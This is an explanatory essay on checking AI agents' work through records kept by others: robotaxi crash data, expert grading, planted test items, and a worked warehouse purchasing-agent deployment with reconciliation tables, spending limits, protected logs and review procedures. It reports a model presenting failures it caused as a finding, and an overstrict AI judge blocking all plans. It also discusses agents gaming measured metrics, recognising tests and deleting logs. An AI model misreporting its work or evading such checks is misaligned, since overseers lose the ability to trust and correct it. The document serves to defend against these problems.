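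The two analyses agree, but they aren't fully independent, because both use Waymo's own crash reports and mileage. No law requires companies to publish their mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for Cruise, a rival with 50 reportable crashes in the data. Still, only a very large mileage error would change the conclusion, since Waymo's 64 crashes would match the human rate only if its cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million. Hiding crashes would also be risky, because the other driver, the police and often a passenger would know about them.

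The figures for human drivers are less certain. Waymo raises its injury benchmark to account for injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which a national estimate puts at 32% of all injury crashes. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.8, and Waymo's advantage would still be 74%, down from 82%.

Insurance claims provide a record started by someone other than the taxi company. A person who is injured or whose car is damaged has a reason to file, and doesn't need the company's cooperation. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25 million driverless miles. Waymo (2024) reports 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than for people driving recent cars with features such as automatic emergency braking. Claims records can also be incomplete, because people may settle small damage privately and an injury claim can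 take years to resolve.

None of these records covers everything a passenger or a city would want to know. They omit cases where a robotaxi blocks a fire engine without touching it. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data omit untouched vehicles too. Its comparison also excludes motorways, and none of its cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. It would like to compare them with taxi drivers, but there are no public data on taxi drivers' crashes and mileage.

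The biggest limitation is that crashes are rare. At 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, a car that drives 50,000 miles a year has one about every 16 years, so its own record can't show whether it drives well. Similarly, if a software update doubled the crash rate, the fleet would need to drive roughly 13 million miles before the developer could reliably detect the increase from crash counts. The developer has to test the update by other means before release, then use the crash record to check how good those tests were.

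The delay may also grow. Teoh and colleagues consider their method unsustainable as fleets expand, because someone has to read every crash description. Most of this reading could be avoided without new sensors if every company had to report its mileage and if crash reports used the same definitions for human and automated drivers.

### When only an expert can judge

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested whether models can do its own work, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. No instrument can measure whether a chart is clear, so Epoch's staff grade each result by hand, using the checklist they would apply to a colleague's work.

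In the latest round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of many standard tests. A top score on those tests therefore didn't mean that a model's work was good enough for Epoch to use without changes.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the checklist on average. Epoch still counts that as failure because it would reject or revise work of that quality from a person.

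Experts can also catch a mistake that looks like a result. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The data were genuine and the percentage was right, so a reader had to know how such experiments go wrong to see that the low limit had caused the failures.

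The checklist is Epoch's own, and another employer might accept work that Epoch would send back. Epoch also changes the set of tasks. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and its staff now use AI for that step. The remaining tasks therefore make the models look slightly worse than they are. Grading is also laborious. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count 11 tasks in the October round, so grading six models meant judging 66 pieces of work even with a single attempt at each. A company that graded everything its agents produced this way would save little by using them.

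### Substitutes for a record

Most companies can afford to have experts read only some of an agent's work. Mixing in work by people, without telling the experts which is which, guards against bias from graders who expect machines to fail or to succeed. Having two experts grade some of the same pieces shows how much the scores depend on the grader's taste. If the experts often disagree about whether a memo is acceptable, a small difference between two agents' scores is weak evidence that one is better.

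The outcome usually shows only how the chosen option turned out, so waiting for it is a less objective check than it seems. Suppose an agent picks 5 of 100 applicants and a year later 4 of the 5 are doing well. If 70 of the 100 would have done well, picking 5 at random would do at least as well 53% of the time. The company can't find out whether the figure was 70, because it never saw the other 95 at work. Medical advice has a similar problem. Most people with a sore throat recover within a week whatever anyone tells them, so their recovery is poor evidence that the advice was right.

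An agent that negotiates can choose the baseline for measuring its savings. It may report that it saved $8,000 by paying $92,000 for equipment with a list price of $100,000, when the seller would have taken $85,000. Nobody can rerun the negotiation to check whether a lower price was possible. A company with 60 similar contracts could randomly assign half to the agent and half to its human buyers, then compare the average discounts. If discounts have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the comparison has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it would reveal a difference of 4 or 5 points but probably not one of 2. It would measure the agent's average performance but wouldn't show how well the agent did on any particular contract.

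A report that nothing turned up is especially hard to check, because an agent that barely looked can send the same report as one that searched thoroughly. A checker can tell them apart by planting items that the agent should find. If a librarian hides 20 relevant papers in a collection and the agent finds 18, its true success rate on such papers is probably between 68% and 99%. That range is wide, but it excludes 50%.

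A second search can even give an estimate of what nobody has found. Biologists count animals this way, by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. Suppose an agent finds 40 papers and a librarian finds 30, of which 24 are the same. The agent found 24 of the librarian's 30, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the papers that exist, the total is

40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50.

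Together the two searches found 46 of an estimated 50 papers, so about four are still missing. The estimate depends on the searches being independent. If both used a database that lacks another 20 papers, the calculation would still give 50 when the true number was 70.

In research, experimenters can create a version of the planted item by withholding an answer that people have already found. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. The hidden paper let the experimenters measure inventiveness, which otherwise only an expert could judge. But the test used a single paper, and it will lose its value once new models have seen that paper.

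Planted cases also have to be as hard as real ones. A lawyer might add an overruled judgment to an agent's files to see whether the agent notices. If the judgment is famous, catching it is little evidence that the agent would catch an obscure one. The agent might also recognise the test, as the diesel cars did, and take more care than usual.

### Drift towards what is easy to measure

Companies have good reason to begin with tasks that produce an easily checked record, because they will notice when an agent gets one wrong. Problems start when people check only the part of a job that is measured. If a law firm checks only that citations are real, an agent can lower the firm's error rate while writing worse memos, by citing a few well-known cases and leaving out the unfavorable one that the other side will use.

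Economists have studied the same problem with human employees. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) showed that when an employer can measure only one of two duties, a strong reward for that duty draws effort away from the other, so the employer sometimes does best with a fixed wage and no bonus. The model assumes a worker who cares about pay and effort, which an AI agent may not. But developers train many models by rewarding measured results, which can favour the measured duty in much the same way.

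Tests of agents show a similar imbalance. Chen and colleagues reviewed 64 benchmarks for agents that operate computers or robots. Most of the explicit scoring measured whether the agent carried out actions. Only 3 benchmarks separately tested whether the agent could tell whether it had succeeded, and only 5 tested whether it could predict the effects of its next action. A developer who trains for high scores on these benchmarks has little direct incentive to improve either ability, although a company that relies on an agent's reports needs both.

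The drift can also change what people ask for. A manager who has to justify an agent's cost can show how many refunds it processed, but not how many customers it talked out of a bad purchase. Over a few years the company may come to define good service as fast refunds without anyone having decided that it should. Interviewing a few customers each month, including some who never asked for a refund, would give the manager at least some evidence about the rest of the agent's work.

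## Designing a deployment around the checks available

A company can't change which tasks leave a record, but it can choose which of them to give to an agent, when money moves and who looks into a mismatch. Suppose a warehouse wants an AI agent to buy its supplies, such as paper, tape and cleaning products, and expects it to place about 1,000 orders a month. Before the first order, the manager can work through six steps:

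1. List what the agent will do and what it will report.
2. For each report, name a record that someone else makes.
3. Find out what the report and the record share.
4. Set a tolerance and a deadline for each comparison.
5. Decide who acts on a discrepancy and what stops in the meantime.
6. Let the agent act alone only where the first five steps have produced a working check.

If a company starts with the last step, giving the agent a payment card, it won't find out which records are missing until it needs them.

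### Matching reports with records

For an order of 40 boxes of paper, at 12 kg and $30 each, the first four steps might produce this table:

| Agent's report | Outside record | What the two may share | Tolerance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We need 40 boxes" | Paper used in earlier months | Stock figures the agent can edit | Twice normal use | Before ordering |
| "I ordered 40 boxes" | Supplier's confirmation and order number | The agent's order form | None | One hour |
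| "40 boxes arrived" | Dock scale | Delivery note | 6 kg | Before the driver leaves |
| "The bill is $1,200" | Invoice sent straight to the accounts office | Quantity on the order form | None | Before payment |
| "I paid the supplier $1,200" | Bank statement | Bank details the agent entered | None | Three working days |
| "The price was good" | Quotes that a person requests | Suppliers the agent suggested | A person decides | Monthly sample |

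The third column is the most likely to change the plan. If the agent types 400 instead of 40, the supplier will confirm, deliver and bill for 400 boxes, and a three-way match will show no discrepancy. Only the record of past use is independent of the order form. Likewise, if a fraudster emails new bank details, the statement will still show a payment of exactly $1,200. Somebody has to phone the supplier, on a number the company already had, before the details are changed.

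Each deadline is the last moment when the result is still useful. While the driver is at the dock, the warehouse can easily prove that two boxes are missing, but a week later it can't do so easily. Before relying on a yearly stock total, the manager should work out the smallest loss it could detect, as nuclear material accountants do.

Each expected record also needs a deadline, because otherwise its absence won't trigger an alarm. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes an AI agent that trades shares with simulated money at real market prices. The broker's system once replied with a success code but no order number. Zhang's software recorded the orders as submitted and used up five one-time trading rules on trades that never took place. No automatic check detected the mistake, and the operator found it by reading the journal. The software now treats a reply without an order number as an error.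 A warehouse without that rule could run out of paper while its agent waited for a delivery that would never arrive.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the agent gets 2% of its orders wrong and each error costs $200. The monthly loss is

1,000 × 0.02 × $200 = $4,000.

For $1 an order, a worker can weigh the load and software can compare the weight with the order and the invoice. This check might catch 90% of the errors, which would save the warehouse $3,600 for $1,000, a net gain of $2,600. For $5 an order, someone can open the boxes, count the contents and ask the department whether it wanted them. Doing this for every order would cost $5,000, more than the errors cost, so it would lose money even if it caught them all.

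A check pays for itself when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of the check.

If the $5 check also catches 90% of errors and is the only check, it is worth making when an error would cost more than 5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.9) ≈ $278. After the $1 check, only 0.2% of orders are still wrong, so the threshold rises to about $2,800. The warehouse should therefore reserve the $5 check for orders large enough that an error would cost more than that. This assumes that the second check catches 90% of the errors the first one missed. If both checks rely on the same misprinted delivery note, the second may catch almost none of them, which is a common-cause failure.

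To save the full $3,600, the warehouse must also find each error in time to avoid the whole loss. If it finds the errors after paying and recovers only half the money, it saves $1,800.

Responding to alarms also costs money. If each alarm takes $10 of someone's time and 1% of correct orders set one off, the warehouse spends $280 handling 18 real alarms and about 10 false ones, and its gain falls to $2,320. It would break even if about a quarter of correct orders set off false alarms. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' experiments with robots, the break-even rate was far lower. The monitors in that study passed 61 of 75 comparisons on ordinary measures of detection and timing, but none of the 15 that tested whether acting on their alarms reduced the total cost. A company should therefore include the cost of responding to alarms when it works out what a check costs.

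### How many orders to sample

The warehouse can also use the $5 check on a random sample of orders to estimate how often the agent is wrong. If the agent got 1% of orders wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 299 orders would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So 299 checks without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, at a cost of $1,495. If the sample contains one error, the manager needs 473 checks in total to reach the same conclusion. An agent that gets 2% of orders wrong would almost certainly fail, since 299 of its orders would contain about six errors on average.

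The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Someone picks the orders at random, after the agent has filed its report.
- The check never misses an error. If it catches only 90%, the manager needs 332 clean checks.
- Errors are unrelated. If one wrong price list spoils 50 orders at once, 299 orders are worth far fewer than 299 separate tests.
- The agent and its work stay the same. After a change of model or a batch of new suppliers, the count should start again.

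Sampling does little to protect against rare, very large losses. Suppose one order in 10,000 sends $300,000 to a fraudster. The average loss is $30,000 a month, more than seven times the cost of the ordinary errors, yet a sample of 299 orders has a 97% chance of including no such fraud. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take nearly 30,000 checks that find no fraud, or two and a half years of orders. The average also understates the risk to a company that a single such loss would bankrupt.

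The warehouse needs a hard limit instead. The payment system could refuse any payment above $5,000 unless a person approves it, and limit the daily total for each supplier so that the agent can't get around this by splitting a large payment into small ones. These limits work even if nobody knows how likely a loss is. Zhang's trading software also limits the value of each order and the number of trades a day. Its value limits never block the sale of an option the account already holds, because blocking the sale could trap the owner in a losing position. For the same reason, the warehouse's limits shouldn't stop the agent from cancelling an order.

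These limits belong in the payment software, not in the agent's instructions. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that an instruction like "Handle my travel" sets no spending ceiling and leaves unclear whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. The agent can misread or forget even a precise instruction.

### When the records disagree

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, separates verification, which produces evidence about what an agent did, from governance, which determines what the system must do with that evidence. A warehouse that buys a scale and comparison software has only the first. Its response rules might look like this:

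| Discrepancy | Who acts, and by when | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Load is 24 kg too light | Dock worker counts the boxes before the driver leaves | Payment for missing boxes |
| No order number after an hour | Buyer phones the supplier that day | New orders for the item |
| Order is more than twice normal use | Department head answers within a day | That order |
| Supplier's bank details change | Finance manager phones the supplier before the next payment | All payments to that supplier |
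| Third unexplained discrepancy in a week | Purchasing manager investigates the same day | The agent's right to order alone |
| Agent tries to delete a log | Security staff respond at once | All the agent's write access |

The last row follows official advice. In May 2026 six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to TechInformed, the guidance recommends holding any request to delete logs or audit records until a person approves it.

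The agent may suggest an explanation for a discrepancy, but only the person responsible should be able to close the discrepancy, and only by recording a cause and attaching evidence. Otherwise, stock explanations such as "timing difference" will soon be accepted without evidence.

An action may also continue after the agent asks for it to stop. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends that a robot's software confirm that one movement has stopped before it starts a conflicting one. Similarly, if the agent asks to cancel an order for 40 boxes and immediately orders 40 from another supplier, the warehouse may receive 80. The agent should wait until the first supplier confirms the cancellation.

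Sometimes the person who has to approve an order is ill or asleep. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises companies to refuse the action by default in that case. Refusing is safe for an unusual payment, but it could leave the warehouse without tape. The manager should name a deputy and let staff buy a short list of essentials by hand.

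### Verdicts the agent can't overrule

Response rules work only if the agent has to obey them. Afoud and Wu's design, VReAct, builds this into the agent's software. A separate component accepts or rejects each piece of work, and a controller enforces the decision. Rejected work goes back to the stage that produced it. After a fixed number of rejections, the agent must stop and name the check it failed. A purchasing agent that couldn't find a budget code would then stop and report this instead of making one up.

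The design uses *gates*, which are fixed rules in ordinary code, and *judges*, which are calls to an AI model for questions no rule can answer. It also has *guards*, which block repeated actions and other loops but don't assess whether anything is correct.

Afoud and Wu tested part of the design on five questions that each required four linked facts. They used a small model with 8 billion parameters and ran most versions of the agent twice on each question:

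| Version of the agent | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0 of 10 | 10 |
| Plain agent with a planner | 0 of 10 | 10 |
| Gates and guards | 8 of 10 | 2 |
| Gates, guards and a planner | 1 of 10 | 9 |
| Gates, guards, a planner and AI judges | 4 of 7 | 3 |

The plain agent never finished a run on its own. Half of its runs ended at a limit of 12 steps, and the rest ended only when the model's provider refused further requests. Being able to stop for a stated reason is an improvement, but these results are weak evidence for verification. The second runs with gates and guards gave the same results as the first, so 8 of 10 means four questions out of five. The guards alone might also explain the difference, since one stops the agent from repeating a search. Afoud and Wu plan to test gates and guards separately. No version gave a wrong answer, so the pilot couldn't show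 what a warehouse operator most needs to know, whether the checks would catch a confident false report.

The results are more useful as a guide to building checks. Gates made eight of the nine successful corrections and needed no extra model calls. One AI judge rejected all five plans it saw, often because a plan didn't guarantee what a later search would find, which no plan can do. If verdicts are binding, a judge with impossible standards can block all the agent's work. Afoud and Wu suggest using a judge during development and turning each mistake it catches repeatedly into a fixed rule. For example, if the judge keeps finding orders addressed to the warehouse's old site, a few lines of code can compare each order's address with the current one.

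Every step can pass its check and the final result can still be wrong. In one of the planner's runs, each step returned a plausible name and passed, but the final answer was James Cook instead of Sebastian Cabot. A purchase can go wrong in the same way if the agent buys the right cartridge at the right price for a printer the warehouse no longer owns. At least one check has to compare the finished result with the original need.

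### Paying late and starting small

The warehouse can reduce the cost of errors by paying only after the weight matches the invoice. If two boxes are missing, it pays $60 less instead of asking for a refund. But some suppliers demand payment in advance, and others give discounts for paying early. If the average order is $300, losing a 2% discount on every order would cost $6,000 a month, more than all the agent's errors cost. So the rule is worth having only for suppliers that offer no discount or whose goods usually arrive before the discount expires.

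Small, reversible first steps limit the loss from a bad choice. Before buying 40 boxes of paper from a new supplier, the agent could order five. Suppose the extra delivery costs $15 and the paper has a 5% chance of being unusable. The trial order reduces the possible loss from $1,200 to $150, which saves about $52 on average. With a familiar supplier and a 0.5% chance, the average saving is about $5, less than the delivery fee.

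### Records and results the agent can't reach

The dock scale should send its readings to a database that the agent can't edit, and the accounts office should download the bank statement itself. Separate logins take some work to set up, and the agent will occasionally have to wait for a person to correct a typing error.

The agent's log needs similar protection. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026) compares three harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to its tools. None produces a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Until they do, a company can copy each log entry to a separate system as the agent works. IMDA describes a stricter arrangement at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company with a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside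 the agent's authority, and a tamper-proof ledger records every step, including blocked actions.

The agent also shouldn't see every detail of a failed check. If it learns that the load was 24 kg light, it can look for an explanation that accounts for exactly 24 kg. In FinBalance's bookkeeping test, models that saw the differences in their accounts fixed many totals but missed more contradictions in the documents. The warehouse could tell the agent that the order is on hold and which document to recheck, but show the number only to the person investigating. Withholding details slows down honest corrections, so it makes sense to show the full error when the agent has nothing to gain from forcing an answer, as with a missing postcode.

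The scale will eventually break, and counting all 50 of a working day's deliveries by hand, at $5 each, would cost $250 a day. The manager might instead have staff count all large loads and ten random others, and lower the agent's spending limit until the scale works again. Staff must also be able to see that the check has stopped, because a broken instrument may raise no alarms. In Zhang's system, four trading strategies went unmonitored for days because they still had "draft" status, while every screen showed them as normal. Such strategies now carry a permanent "not monitored" label. At the warehouse, staff could detect a faulty scale by weighing a known 20 kg weight every morning.

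### How much authority to grant

Zhu and Cai use the term *justified delegation* for giving an agent a task only when there is evidence that the agent is competent at it, stays within its authority, leaves proof of the outcome and can return to a safe state after a failure. They offer this as a rule of thumb, not a measurement.

In the warehouse, the agent might begin by drafting orders that a person sends. After 299 clean checks, it could send orders of up to $300 for returnable goods from approved suppliers, and after another clean sample, orders of up to $5,000. People would still choose suppliers and sign long contracts, because no record shows whether the agent did those tasks well.

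The automation company Dayos did something similar with its internal IT requests, according to IMDA. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
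| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose the problem and act after an engineer approves |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

Dayos doesn't give error rates, so its example shows that the method is workable but not how well it works.

Zhang's trading agent provides some evidence of what happens when a company removes an approval step. Each night the agent reviewed its day and could propose changes to its own trading rules. For two and a half weeks the operator had to approve each change, which took a median of 8.8 hours. He accepted four changes and rejected two because he disagreed with the agent about the market. Both rejected changes had passed every automatic check. For the next five weeks, changes that passed the automatic checks took effect within about two minutes, and the agent made 56 of these. The operator removed 11 of the 19 rules it had added, after a median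 of eight days.

Human review therefore continued, but later. Zhang cautions that removing a rule doesn't prove it was wrong. He was also judging his own system, as both author and operator, with no real money at stake. Late review can be acceptable for a trading rule that someone can delete, but it is much less useful for goods the warehouse has already paid for and opened.

An agent's authority should also shrink automatically. If Zhang's account falls too far below its peak value, changes again require approval until a person resets the system. The account never fell that far during the test, so nobody knows how well this rule works. The warehouse could apply the same rule after a third unexplained discrepancy in a week.

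### Official rules on logs and oversight

The six agencies advise introducing agents gradually and limiting them to low-risk tasks, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary (2026). TechInformed reports that the agencies also want a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse, and several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs. If those systems all read the same log, they don't provide independent measurements.

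The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties that the European Union's AI Act will impose on companies that use high-risk systems. Companies must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. For the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

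A purchasing agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. Even for systems that do, the logging rule covers only the system's own logs, so a company could comply without comparing a log with a delivery or a bank statement. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short if a supplier can dispute an invoice after a year.

### Do the checks use up the savings?

Suppose the agent saves $6 of staff time per order, and the human buyers it replaces got 1% of orders wrong, which cost $2,000 a month. Compared with those buyers, the warehouse would save:

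| Arrangement | Cost of errors | Checks and alarms | Monthly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without checks | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Agent with the $1 check | $400 | $1,280 | $6,320 |
| Agent with a perfect $5 check on every order | $0 | $5,200 | $2,800 |

The cheap check increases the saving, but the expensive one costs more than it recovers. The comparison slightly overstates the agent's advantage, because the $1 check would also have saved the human buyers about $600 a month. If both use the check, the agent still comes out about $5,700 ahead.

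Small companies have a stronger objection, because setting up a check costs about the same however many orders a company has. If connecting the scale to the accounts costs $5,000, the warehouse, which gains $2,320 a month, recovers that in just over two months. A business with 50 orders a month would need more than three and a half years to do so.

The objection also holds for work that takes as long to check as to do. A person who wants to know whether the agent chose the best supplier for a three-year contract has to repeat most of the research. A company may do better to have people do such work with the agent's help. The six agencies also advise organisations to consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes instead of giving them to an agent. For example, a standing monthly delivery of tape may be cheaper than an agent that reorders it.

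### Will reviewers keep looking?

People stop looking carefully when almost everything they see is correct. A clerk who reviews all 1,000 orders finds an error in one of every 50. If the clerk sees only the 28 orders flagged by the $1 check, about two-thirds contain errors. Showing people fewer cases therefore works better than telling them to concentrate. The level of detail they see also matters. Zhu and Cai note that someone who approves a general plan can't catch a wrong detail in one command, while someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

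IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they decide, since few interventions and fast decisions may mean that they approve everything. But if the agent rarely makes mistakes, a careful reviewer will rarely reject anything either. To tell the two apart, the manager can plant discrepancies, for example by changing 40 boxes to 400 on an order before the reviewer sees it. The software must then stop the altered order from reaching the supplier even if the reviewer approves it.

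A reviewer who misses one error in five has an 11% chance of catching all of ten planted errors, but only a 1% chance of catching all of twenty. Planting twenty errors over a few months will therefore usually show that such a reviewer is missing some, and each takes only a few minutes. Reviewers should know that there are planted errors, but not which ones they are. If they find out by accident, they may treat every real discrepancy as a test.

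A person may also miss a case because the screen is misleading. Zhang's software once displayed the time an order went to the broker as the time of the trade, and the operator misunderstood his own position for 17 hours. The software now displays the two times separately. A purchasing screen should likewise distinguish "ordered", "confirmed", "received" and "paid", and show which outside record supports each one.
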